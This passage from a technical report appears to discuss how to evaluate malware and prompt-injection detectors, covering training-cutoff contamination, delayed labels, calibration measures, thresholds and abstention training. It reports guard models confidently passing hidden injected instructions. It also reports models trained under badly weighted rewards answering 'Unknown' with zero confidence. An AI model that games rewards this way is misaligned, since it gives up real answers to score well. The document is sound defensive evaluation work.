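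A train-test split that is sound for other detectors can be invalid for a language model. *EMBER2024* (2025) provides 52 weeks of files for training, up to 21 September 2024, and the next 12 weeks for testing. A language model with a cutoff in mid-2025 could have learned about any of these files. Restricting the test to files from after the cutoff leaves far fewer of them. Qian and colleagues had only seven malicious apps for LAMD's post-cutoff test.

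The second constraint should be similarly extended to require that harmless and malicious files are about equally likely to appear in the model's training data. This is hard to arrange. Copyright prevents researchers from sharing most commercial software (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*), so the harmless half of a public test set may lean towards open-source programs, whose code a language model has probably processed in training. A model could then do well by labelling familiar code benign.

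A model's training cutoff is uncertain. Developers usually publish one date, but later training phases may use newer data, and a company can update a model without changing its name. An evaluator should therefore record the exact model version and leave a margin of several months after the stated cutoff. Undisclosed training data is a problem even with small research detectors. *PhantomCall* (2026) reports that repeated requests for the data behind two published detectors were unsuccessful.

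Tools can make a model's training cutoff irrelevant, because an agent can look up a file's fingerprint in a malware database and get other people's verdicts, however recent the file. This is sensible in daily use, but a test that allows it partly measures the database. Lookups could also cause a model to miss attacks if it treats "no record found" as evidence that a file is safe, since that is the expected result for a new attack. Running the test with and without lookups would separate these effects.

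Even a clean split by cutoff can't distinguish new attacks from harder ones, because malware may have become harder to detect over the same period. Comparing two models with different cutoffs could help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A's cutoff is in 2024 and model B's is in 2025, and that both miss 20% of malware from 2023. On malware that appeared between the two cutoffs, A misses 35% and B misses 28%. B could have learned about those files in training, so its rise of eight points suggests that they are harder. A's rise is seven points larger, and those seven points are an estimate of the effect of novelty. This assumes that harder files affect both models equally, which is more plausible for two versions of one model than for models from different companies. None of the malware studies discussed so far made this comparison.

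### Labels that arrive late

The newest files are the most likely to be unfamiliar, but they also have the least reliable labels. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier work showing that antivirus verdicts take about a year to stabilize. *EMBER2024* includes a "challenge set" of files that were labeled malicious only after VirusTotal's engines rescanned them at least 30 days later. The files span all 64 weeks of collection, including the training period, so the set tests detection of malware that evades antivirus engines rather than malware from a later date.

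Early labels can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new files are malicious, but antivirus engines have flagged only 60 of them. A language model catches 50 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40. Its apparent miss rate is 17%, but its true miss rate is 40%, and the 10 malicious files that only the model caught count as false alarms. According to Raff and colleagues, public labels can also lag behind what security companies know, because those companies share only older or partial detection methods through VirusTotal.

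If an evaluator waits a year for better labels, newer models may have trained on the files by then. The evaluator can avoid this by collecting verdicts from a fixed model version while the files are new, storing them, and scoring them after the labels settle. The result will describe a year-old model, but the files will have been new to it.

### Old malware with a new date

A later date doesn't guarantee a new kind of attack. The researchers behind *PhantomCall* trained a detector on Windows malware submitted to MalwareBazaar in 2024 and compared its families with those in two test sets from 2025. They calculated two figures for each set:

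$$\text{family overlap} = \frac{\text{test families also in training}}{\text{all test families}}$$

$$\text{sample coverage} = \frac{\text{test files from families in training}}{\text{all test files with a family label}}$$

| | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Families also in training | 49 of 66 (74%) | 47 of 65 (72%) |
| Labelled files from those families | 97% | 95% |

About a quarter of the families were new, but they accounted for only 3% to 5% of the labelled files. A detector could miss every file from the new families and still catch 95% of the labelled malware.

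About 14% of the files had no family label, but even if all of those belonged to new families, known families would still account for more than 80% of each set. The researchers kept only files that the detector already flagged, which probably favoured familiar malware, so known families could make up a smaller share of all the malware of 2025. Still, the general pattern isn't surprising, since industry partners told Chow and colleagues that they still find old malware in circulation years after it first appeared.

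Even a file from a known family can be hard to recognise. *AndroTruth* (2025) divides later Android malware into families that were in the training data and families that weren't. It tested whether classifiers could name a file's family, not whether they could detect malware. They named the known families much less accurately than they did under a random split, so the families themselves had changed. A new family can also behave like old ones, as the "fynloski" malware in *Trident* did. An evaluator has to check separately whether a file's date, family and behaviour are new.

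### What each remedy establishes

| Remedy | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Holding out whole families | The detector's own training examples included none from that family | Whether general training covered the family, or a similar one did |
| Building new samples | The exact file was in no training data | Whether its methods were familiar, and whether real attacks resemble it |
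| Changing a file but keeping its behaviour | Whether the verdict depends on surface details | Whether the behaviour was familiar |
| Withholding the labels | Nobody could train or tune a model on the answers | Whether the inputs were familiar |
| Testing for memorisation | A positive result shows that the model knew the file | A negative result doesn't show that it didn't |

Holding out families works only if the evaluator keeps all their samples out of training and validation. In *MAD-OOD*, Ige, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2025) claim an AUC of 0.911 on unseen families without using such samples in training. But by their own description, the training and validation sets include examples of the supposedly unseen data, so the score is weak evidence about performance on new malware.

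Newly built samples give the strongest guarantee that the exact input is new to the model. Rizzo and Ropek's packages and Quesma's backdoored programs couldn't have been in any model's training data before the researchers made them. Such samples lose this guarantee once they are public, or if the model's provider trains on the requests it receives. Their makers also choose the attacks, so the miss rate depends on those choices. Real files from after the cutoff are more representative, but they may have leaked into the training data in some form. A test that includes both kinds is more convincing than a test with only one.

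Variants are most useful when tested alongside the original sample. If a model catches a known sample but misses a version with renamed functions and reordered code, its correct verdict on the original depended on surface details and may have come from memory. If it catches both, it may have recognised the behaviour, but that behaviour could still be common in its training data.

Withheld labels, as in AWS's Deception Benchmark, matter most for a public benchmark that developers use repeatedly.

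An evaluator can test for memorisation by giving the model only a file's name or fingerprint and asking for its malware family, or by giving it the first half of the file and asking for the rest. A correct answer that guessing can't explain is good evidence of contamination. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the file is new to the model, because the model may have learned from the file without being able to reproduce it, or may know the family from other samples.

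### A procedure for measuring novelty

1. **Check the dates.** Record the model version and its stated cutoff, then find the earliest public trace of each attack, including write-ups. Exclude anything from before the cutoff plus a margin, and draw harmless files from the same period.
2. **Remove copies.** Compare the test files with all the fine-tuning data, prompt examples and threshold data, and discard exact and near duplicates.
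3. **Set the threshold on earlier files.** *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), a protocol for a planned study, reserves the last weeks before the test period for this. It also runs one random split of the same files, to show how much that would inflate the score.
4. **Collect the verdicts at once.** Turn off lookups, store every answer with its confidence, and repeat the run with lookups if the deployed system uses them.
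5. **Test for memorisation.** Report files that the model recognises separately from the rest.
6. **Add new samples and variants.** Keep their results apart from those for real files, because the evaluator chose how many to make and how hard they are.
7. **Label the files again later.** Score the stored verdicts against both the early and the settled labels, and publish both results.
8. **Report the degree of novelty.** Sort the attacks by what is new about them, and give the number of files and the miss rate for each group. Of 400 attacks from after the cutoff, for instance, 352 might be new files from known families, 40 might come from new families with familiar behaviour, and eight might do something with no known precedent. Even if the model caught all eight, its true miss rate on such attacks could be as high as 37%.

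## Which measurements reveal a confident false negative?

An evaluator who has collected a model's verdicts on attacks that were probably new to it still has to decide how to score them. A detector can score almost perfectly on the most common measure of calibration while confidently passing two attacks in five as benign. Some measures meant to correct this have their own problems, so no single measure is enough.

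### Five scores for one set of verdicts

Let $p$ be the attack probability that a detector assigns to an input. A verdict of "benign, 0.92" corresponds to $p = 0.08$. For a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", $p$ is the rescaled token probability of "unsafe".

The miss rate is the share of attacks with $p$ below the threshold $t$, regardless of how far below. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas uses four further measures that depend on the value of $p$ itself.

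Pooled calibration error sorts all $N$ inputs into bins by $p$. Bin $b$ holds $n_b$ inputs, and the measure compares their average attack probability $\bar{p}_b$ with the share $a_b$ that really are attacks:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - a_b\right|$$

Attack-only calibration error applies the same idea to the $N^+$ attacks, for which the real share is always 1. No probability exceeds 1, so all the gaps point the same way and the bins make no difference:

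$$\text{ECE}_{\text{attacks}} = \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{\text{attacks}} (1 - p_i)$$

The attack-class Brier score squares each gap, which gives the largest ones more weight:

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{attacks}} = \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{\text{attacks}} (1 - p_i)^2$$

Severity, or $S$, averages the gap over the set $M$ of missed attacks only:

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} (1 - p_i)$$

Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 judges 10,000 inputs, 100 of them attacks. It scores 60 attacks at 0.9, and the other 40 attacks and every harmless input at 0.01.

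| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 40 / 100 | 0.40 |
| Severity $S$ | 1 − 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Attack-only calibration error | (60 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.99) / 100 | 0.456 |
| Attack-class Brier score | (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.9801) / 100 | 0.398 |
| Pooled calibration error | 0.994 × 0.006 + 0.006 × 0.1 | 0.0065 |

In the last row, the low bin holds 9,940 inputs with an average score of 1%. Forty of them, or 0.4%, are attacks, so the gap is 0.6 percentage points. The high bin holds 60 inputs, all attacks, with a gap of 10 points. The resulting error is well under one percentage point, even though the detector rated 40 attacks as harmless with 99% confidence.

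Liu and colleagues computed the pooled error from the detector's confidence in its chosen label. That version also gives 0.0065 here, but in general it can hide more, because it puts "benign" and "malicious" verdicts of equal confidence in the same bin, where overconfidence in one can cancel out underconfidence in the other.

### Why the pooled error hides missed attacks

Biswas proves that the pooled error can't bound this risk. The setup has $m$ missed attacks, each with an attack probability of at most a small value $\varepsilon$.

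1. Their severity is at least $1 - \varepsilon$, however many harmless inputs the test contains.
2. Each of them makes up $1/N$ of the test and can change the gap in its bin by at most its own weight, so together they can shift the pooled error by at most $m/N$.
3. As harmless inputs are added, $N$ grows and $m/N$ approaches zero, while the severity stays where it was.

In the example, $m/N$ is 40/10,000, or 0.004. The misses can also shift the pooled error down, which makes the detector look better calibrated. If those 40 inputs had been harmless, the pooled error would have been higher, at 0.0105. Because 1% of the inputs are attacks, a detector that scored all 10,000 inputs at 0.01 would have a pooled error of exactly zero while missing every attack.

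The clearest real case in *Confidently Wrong* is the larger Prompt-Guard-2, tested on harmful instructions hidden in documents. Its pooled error was 0.062, but its error on attacks alone was 0.907. The test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a detector that gave every input a zero probability of being an attack would have had a pooled error of 0.072, the share of attacks. On the behaviour-changing instructions, where attacks made up 0.162 of the inputs, both Prompt-Guard models had a pooled error of 0.159. These pooled errors reflect the make-up of the test sets more than the detectors' behaviour.

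Roughly three quarters of the 0.907 attack-only error comes from attacks that the detector caught. The detector missed only 13 of the 60 attacks. It caught the other 47 because its threshold was just 0.004, and the published figures imply that their scores averaged only about 0.12. The error therefore shows that the scores are useless as probabilities, but not that the detector confidently passed most of the attacks.

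### Severity and the threshold

Every miss has $p < t$ and therefore $1 - p > 1 - t$, so

$$S > 1 - t$$

With a threshold of 0.5, $S$ can fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and the 0.99 in the worked example is informative. The thresholds in *Confidently Wrong* leave far less room. (The last two columns are calculated from rounded figures, so the percentages are rough.)

| Detector | Threshold | Lowest possible $S$ | Reported $S$ | Average score of misses, as a share of the threshold |
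|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 0.972 | 0.993–0.999 | 4%–25% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.998–0.999 | 25%–50% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | 0.021 | 0.979 | 0.990–0.996 | 19%–48% |

Biswas's central result is that severity stays between 0.99 and 1.00 while the miss rate ranges from 1% to 97%. Severity varies so little mostly for arithmetic reasons. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 couldn't have had a severity below 0.996 on any test.

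Biswas acknowledges this floor late in the paper, but argues that the missed attacks cluster near zero rather than just under the threshold, with average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, although one reported severity, 0.990, implies an average of 0.010. This argument is convincing for ProtectAI-v2 on direct attacks, where misses averaged about a thirtieth of the threshold. It is weak for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on documents, where misses averaged about half the threshold, as they would if scores were spread evenly between zero and the threshold. The Qwen judge had a severity of 1.000 on every set, but the results don't include the threshold needed to calculate its floor.

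Severity also doesn't measure how many attacks a detector misses, and it can get worse as the detector improves. If the worked example had ten more misses at 0.4, severity would be 0.91. Fixing those ten borderline misses would raise it to 0.99.

The attack-only error and the attack-class Brier score avoid the floor because neither uses the threshold. The share of attacks that score at or below a fixed cut-off, such as 0.05, also avoids it if the cut-off is chosen before the test. That share is 40% in the worked example. Another option is to compare each missed attack's score with the scores of harmless inputs. An attack that scores lower than the typical harmless input fooled the detector completely, whatever scale the detector uses.

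### Scoring only the attacks rewards crying wolf

A detector that gives every input an attack probability of 1 gets zero error and a perfect Brier score when both are measured only on attacks. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016), a study of classifiers for rare classes, makes this objection to Brier scores calculated for the rare class alone.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the general problem that always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy if people judge forecasters only after a disaster. In its simulation of 10,000 outcomes, an ideal forecast had an average error of 0.64, and a forecast that was always 2.5 units too high had an average error of 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the inflated forecast had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35.

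Attack-only error doesn't really measure calibration, either. If 1% of inputs are attacks, a detector that scores every input at 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, but its attack-only error is 0.99. A good detector should give an ambiguous file a middling probability, and the measure penalises it for that if the file turns out to be an attack.

The simplest protection is to publish the harmless half as well. The ordinary pooled Brier score combines the two. If $\pi$ is the share of attacks,

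$$\text{Brier}_{\text{pooled}} = \pi\,\text{Brier}_{\text{attacks}} + (1-\pi)\,\text{Brier}_{\text{harmless}}$$

In the worked example this is 0.01 × 0.398 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or 0.004. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that rare events barely affect the pooled score, which can therefore favour naive systems. The two halves don't have this weakness. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, Prati and Johari (2026) prove that a score of this type is unaffected by the share of attacks only if it depends on the two halves alone. Reporting the halves separately would immediately expose the detector that always answers 1, which would score 0 for attacks and 1 for harmless inputs.

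Lerch and colleagues also point out that it is sound to group cases by the forecast but not by the outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) likewise recommends grouping forecasts with similar values and averaging the outcomes. For a malware detector, that means taking all the files it called benign with, say, 95% to 99% confidence and counting the attacks among them.

### Why a confident "benign" is usually right

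Even that count can mislead if it covers all files. If a detector with a 20% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate scans a million files, 1,000 of them malicious, it calls 989,210 files benign, and 200 of those are attacks. Only 0.02% of its benign verdicts are wrong, so if it states 99% confidence in each one, it is underconfident on average, even though it misses a fifth of the attacks.

With a miss rate of $m$ and a false-alarm rate of $f$, the earlier formula for a clean search becomes

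$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{"benign"}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

When attacks are rare, $\pi$ is tiny and $m$ has little effect on how often benign verdicts are right. If the same detector missed all 1,000 attacks, its benign verdicts would still be right 99.9% of the time.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how the rarity of intrusions affects software that monitors a computer network. He assumed 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a detection rate of 70% and only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, 58% of alarms would be real. He also notes that the absence of an alarm is almost certainly correct whatever the detection rate, which he calls the base-rate fallacy in reverse. On his assumptions, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of events correctly.

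An evaluator therefore has to measure overconfidence separately on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose 2,000 of the million files are of a new kind, 200 of those are malicious, and the detector misses 120 of the 200. The detector still misses 200 attacks across all million files, but within the new group it calls 1,902 files benign and is wrong about 6.3% of them. If it stated 99.9% confidence each time, it made about 63 times as many mistakes as that confidence implies.

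The group must include harmless files and be defined by something other than the verdict or the label, such as the date a file first appeared. The share of benign verdicts that are wrong also depends on the share of attacks in the group. Test sets are often half attacks, and there the detector with a 20% miss rate would be wrong in 17% of its benign verdicts. The formula above uses the miss and false-alarm rates to calculate this figure for whatever share of attacks a user expects.

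A newer measure has the same limitation. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, argue that a five-point gap matters much more at 95% confidence than at 55%, so they divide each mistake by the doubt that the model expressed:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{wrong verdicts}} \frac{1}{1 - \text{confidence}_i}$$

The calibrated size ratio is 1 for a perfectly calibrated detector. A ratio of 10 means that we would expect a calibrated detector to make these mistakes only on a dataset ten times as large. Calibration error can provably be below $1/N$ while the ratio is arbitrarily large.

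In the worked example, each of the 40 misses counts 100 times, so the ratio is 4,000/10,000, or 0.4. This makes the model look cautious rather than overconfident, because the harmless majority dilutes the misses. If all 100 attacks belonged to an unfamiliar group with 900 harmless inputs, the ratio for that group would be 4. A single mistake can also change the ratio greatly. In a test of 1,000 inputs, one mistake at a confidence of 0.9999 adds 10 to the ratio, and one at a confidence of exactly 1 makes it infinite.

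### Miss rates at the same false-alarm rate

Comparing two detectors' miss rates is fair only if the detectors raise about the same number of false alarms. Biswas set each detector's threshold at the score that only 1% of harmless inputs exceed, which ensures about equal false alarms on those inputs.

The choice of harmless inputs used to set the threshold can change the result completely. Biswas set four thresholds for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model, each allowing 1% false alarms on a different set of harmless inputs, and tested each one on the same 60 harmful instructions in documents.

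| Harmless inputs used to set the threshold | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| Direct prompts | 22% |
| Documents like those in the test | 68% |
| Ordinary prompts from the jailbreak collection | 85% |
| Prompts with words typical of injections | 100% |

The 22% makes the detector look best, but it came with false alarms on 14.5% of the harmless documents. The 68% is the fairest measure of what the detector can do with these documents. A test should include both kinds of miss rate. The rate at the frozen threshold, given with its actual false-alarm rate, describes the system as deployed. The rate at a threshold set on harmless inputs from the unfamiliar group shows how much a better threshold could recover. It's best to set that threshold on half of those harmless inputs and measure false alarms on the other half.

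### Would a review of doubtful verdicts find the misses?

A company might send a detector's least confident verdicts to a human analyst. A risk-coverage curve shows how well this would work. Coverage is the share of verdicts that the detector keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. If $X_h$ is the set of verdicts with a confidence of at least $h$, out of $n$ in all, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|X_h|}{n}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{errors in } X_h}{|X_h|}$$

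When confidence is a good guide to accuracy, risk falls as the detector gives up its least confident verdicts. The area under the curve averages the risk over every level of coverage. If $e_k$ is 1 when the verdict at confidence rank $k$ is wrong and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{j}\sum_{k=1}^{j} e_k$$

The most confident verdicts count most toward the area under the risk-coverage curve, because they remain at every level of coverage. The excess area is this area minus the area for a perfect ordering, which ranks every mistake below every correct verdict in confidence.

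In the worked example, the detector is 99% confident in its benign verdicts and 90% confident in its malicious ones. An analyst who reviewed the 60 least confident verdicts would therefore see only the 60 attacks the detector had caught and none of the 40 it had missed. The risk among the remaining verdicts would rise slightly, from 0.400% to 0.402%.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) found milder versions of this in real Android malware classifiers, none of which were language models. The study tested 16 combinations of classifier and confidence measure on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, retraining the classifiers every month. The 400 least confident verdicts each month contained between 17% and 31% of that month's errors, while 400 verdicts picked at random would have contained about 12%. DRMD,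 the classifier with the highest F1, was wrong in 13% of its most confident 1% of verdicts, a higher error rate than across all its verdicts.

Removing doubtful verdicts lowered the F1 of the remaining ones in nine of the 16 combinations, because it discarded correct detections faster than mistakes. The choice of confidence measure made a large difference even when the predictions were identical. One classifier's F1 fell 13 points when verdicts were removed by softmax probability, but rose four when they were removed by a score based on how well an app matched its nearest training examples.

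Herzog and colleagues also explain why calibration can't replace this test. A detector that assigns every verdict a confidence equal to its average accuracy has no calibration error, but those identical scores can't help an analyst choose which verdicts to check.

Biswas predicts that reviewing doubtful verdicts would fail for the prompt-injection detectors, because their misses have a severity near 1, but didn't plot the curves. High severity alone doesn't justify this prediction. If missed attacks score 0.002 and harmless inputs score 0.0001, severity is 0.998, but an analyst who started with the highest scores would still find the attacks first. This may be true of the Qwen judge, because its AUROC on behaviour-changing instructions is 0.909. The prediction is probably right for ProtectAI-v2, which has an AUROC of 0.42.

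Ordinary risk counts false alarms and misses alike, so a security test should also separately count the misses that analysts would find at each level of review. Evaluators should store raw scores for this count, because rounding can turn thousands of different scores into 1.000 and erase their order.

### Unequal costs

A missed credential stealer usually costs far more than a few minutes spent on a harmless file. If a miss costs $c_m$ and a false alarm $c_f$, the average cost per input is

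$$\pi m\,c_m + (1-\pi) f\,c_f$$

Suppose one file in 1,000 is malicious. Detector A misses 40% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless files, while detector B misses 10% and flags 3%. Over a million files, B catches 300 more attacks but raises about 29,000 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if one miss is worse than about 97 false alarms. Accuracy and F1 don't show which detector is better for a given reader, but publishing both error rates lets readers weigh misses against false alarms themselves.

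Costs also determine the best threshold. With trustworthy probabilities, flagging an input is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, the threshold for raising the alarm is an attack probability of about 0.005. A "benign" verdict at 99% confidence implies an attack probability of 0.01, which is high enough to raise the alarm.

A small calibration error can matter here. The rule would flag every input in the worked example, because none scores below 0.01, and the 9,900 false alarms would do more harm than the 40 misses, which are as harmful as 8,000 false alarms. The rule fails because only 0.4% of the inputs scored at 0.01 are attacks. That difference is only 0.006 in the pooled error, but the score is 2.5 times the actual attack rate.

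### How many attacks are enough?

A test with no misses doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. If the true rate is $m$, the chance of seeing no misses among $n$ independent attacks is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit:

$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model misses none of 30 attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, the one-sided 95% confidence limit. A two-sided 95% interval reaches 12%. Lowering the one-sided limit to 3% takes about 100 attacks without a miss, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. The same calculation applies to false alarms, so a model that raises none on 300 harmless files could still have a false alarm rate of 1%, or 10,000 false alarms in a million files.

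Biswas used 30 attacks in each category of hidden instruction. The 22% miss rate for harmful instructions is based on 13 misses, with a 95% interval of 12% to 33%. Biswas sensibly doesn't publish severity when there are fewer than ten misses, but this leaves the best detectors without a figure. The larger Prompt-Guard-2, for example, missed only four jailbreaks. A detector with a 1% miss rate would have to be tested on about 1,000 attacks to produce ten misses.

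These limits assume that the attacks are independent. A thousand prompts built from the same few templates are closer to a few attacks than to a thousand, and the same is true of files from one malware family. Resampling whole families, rather than single files, gives an interval that accounts for this dependence.

### "Suspicious", refusals and unfinished analyses

Instead of answering "benign" or "malicious", a language model may answer "suspicious", refuse the task, or run out of time. How to count these outcomes depends on what the surrounding software does with them. If the model refuses to judge a malicious file, the refusal is a miss if the software lets the file through and a detection if the software blocks it.

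Suppose a model gives the following answers (the numbers are invented).

| Answer | 100 attacks | 1,000 harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 50 | 10 |
| Suspicious | 20 | 90 |
| Refused | 5 | 2 |
| Unfinished | 5 | 18 |
| Benign | 20 | 880 |

| What the software stops | Miss rate | Harmless files stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Only "malicious" | 50% | 1% |
| "Malicious" and "suspicious" | 30% | 10% |
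| Everything except "benign" | 20% | 12% |

The same answers give a miss rate of 20%, 30% or 50%, depending on the rule applied. An evaluator should apply the software's actual rule to both attacks and harmless files, and publish the full counts so that readers with a different rule can calculate their own rates.

Leaving out the unclear answers would give a miss rate of 29%, which matches none of the three systems. That rate is also probably too low, because the analyses that fail may well be of the largest or best-disguised files. Some unfinished analyses end in a "benign" verdict. If an agent opened three of a package's 40 files before it stopped, the evaluator should count that verdict as benign but record how little the agent had examined.

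Answers without a verdict have no $p$. Filling in 0.5 would invent a confidence that the model never gave, so it is better to calculate severity and Brier scores from the remaining answers and state how many are missing. An answer such as "suspicious, 0.85" is also ambiguous, because 0.85 may be the model's confidence in the label "suspicious" rather than the probability of an attack. The prompt should ask for the probability of an attack.

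### What to report

These figures should be for the unfamiliar group, with the same figures for familiar inputs beside them and a 95% interval for each rate. The last column uses the worked example and treats its 10,000 inputs as the unfamiliar group.

| Figure | Report it with | What it reveals | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate at the frozen threshold | The false-alarm rate, and the number of attacks and families | How the deployed system performs | 40%, with no false alarms |
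| Miss rate at 1% false alarms | The harmless inputs used to set the threshold | Whether a better threshold would help | Not available, because the harmless inputs all have the same score |
| Share of attacks scoring 0.05 or less | The same share for harmless inputs | How many attacks look harmless to the detector | 40% of attacks, 100% of harmless inputs |
| Severity $S$ | The floor $1 - t$ and the number of misses | How confident the misses are | 0.99, floor 0.50, 40 misses |
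| Attack-class Brier score | The score for harmless inputs | How far scores are from the truth in each class | 0.398 and 0.0001 |
| Error rate of "benign" verdicts at each level of confidence | The expected share of attacks | Whether a user can rely on the stated confidence | 0.4% wrong at 99% confidence |
| Misses found by reviewing the least confident verdicts | The number of verdicts reviewed | Whether review would catch the misses | None of 40 after 60 reviews |
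| Counts of "suspicious", refused and unfinished | The rule that the software applies to each | How far the miss rate depends on that rule | None |

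## How can a system withhold a verdict it cannot support?

A system that withheld its verdict when the evidence was inadequate would mark some attacks as undecided instead of confidently labeling them benign. To withhold a verdict, the system needs a sign that the evidence is inadequate, but a confidently wrong answer usually contains none. The remedies differ mainly in where that sign comes from.

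### An "inconclusive" option in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to give the model a third label for cases it cannot decide. Crull retested Qwen3-4B on the same Windows programs with a prompt that also allowed "inconclusive". The model changed some wrong verdicts to "inconclusive", but it changed more correct ones. It also changed many correct "benign" verdicts to "malware", so false alarms rose, although accuracy on the malware improved.

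To be useful, the inconclusive option has to remove wrong verdicts at a higher rate than correct ones, though it may still remove more correct verdicts in total. Under the first prompt, about 1,045 of the 1,844 verdicts (57%) were correct, so if the model had picked files at random to call inconclusive, about 43% of them would have been errors. A useful option would have a clearly higher share. In Crull's test the share was below half, so the model's choice of files was at best slightly better than chance.

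The prompt may partly explain this. It gives criteria for answering "malware" and "benign", but not "inconclusive". Qwen3-4B is also a small model that could barely tell the two groups apart, so it had little basis for identifying its weak verdicts. A stronger model with a clear rule for "inconclusive" might do better, but Crull tested only Qwen3-4B.

### Training a model to express doubt

Recalibrating a guard model rescales the scores of a finished model. Training can instead reward a model for stating an accurate confidence in the first place. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer and a confidence $q$, then gave it the reward

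$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the average reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This rises with $p$, so the model gains both by finding better answers and by being honest about them.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. It was then tested on similar questions and on six other collections of general-knowledge, science and maths questions.

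| | Similar questions: accuracy | Similar questions: calibration error | Other collections: accuracy | Other collections: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for accuracy and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward almost eliminated the calibration error on similar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other collections it halved the error relative to ordinary training, but the remaining 0.21 is seven times the error on similar questions. What the model learned about its own reliability therefore carried over only partly to new material.

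A badly balanced reward can backfire. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, multiplied the calibration penalty by a weight $k$, which makes the average reward for an honest answer

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

With $k = 2$ this is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. At $p = 0.3$, an honest attempt receives −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero receives 0. When Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the $k = 2$ reward, its accuracy on the hardest questions in one collection was 9.6%, compared with 20.3% with $k = 1$ and 21.0% under a reward for correct answers only. On one set of maths problems, the $k = 2$ model got almost none right. Some of the models trained with poorly designed rewards wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

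A security verdict has only two possible labels, so the more likely one has at least a 50% chance of being right, and an honest verdict never has a negative expected reward when $k = 2$. But under a logarithmic penalty that Tan and colleagues also tested, the expected reward for an honest answer is negative when $p$ is below about 0.65. A model that was 60% sure a file was benign would then score better by giving an answer the grader counts as wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

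Developers can also reward abstention directly. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering scores $2p - 1$ on average, so abstaining scores higher only when $p$ is below 0.5. This suits open questions, where the best guess may well be more likely wrong than right. With only two labels, the likelier one always has a $p$ of at least 0.5, so the model never gains by abstaining. To make it abstain when it is less than 95% sure, the penalty for a wrong verdict would have to be 19 points.

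*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' experiment with rewards for abstaining. But all these experiments used question answering or maths, and none measured missed attacks. It is also unclear how much of this training current chatbots have had, because the companies behind leading reasoning models don't document their reward functions (*Honesty over Accuracy*, 2025).

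The main weakness of trained confidence against new attacks is that the model learns when to doubt from the mistakes it made in training. If an attack looks to it like the harmless packages it judged correctly then, even a well-trained model will be highly confident. Training on files from after the model's knowledge cutoff, with labels that have had time to settle, would supply more realistic mistakes, but only of kinds that someone has already found.

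### Separate detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another approach leaves the verdict alone and adds a second score for how unfamiliar the input is. Many such scores use the network's hidden state $h$, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the answer. For each known class $c$, the developer records the average hidden state $\mu_c$ of the training examples and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how they vary around it. The Mahalanobis distance of a new input is

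$$D(h) = \min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)}$$

In effect, this measures distance in standard deviations. If training examples typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 unit in another, an input 5 units away has a distance of 0.5 if it lies in the first direction and 5 if it lies in the second. The system withholds its verdict when the distance exceeds a threshold. A related method fits a mixture of bell curves to the hidden states and withholds the verdict when their combined density at $h$ is low.

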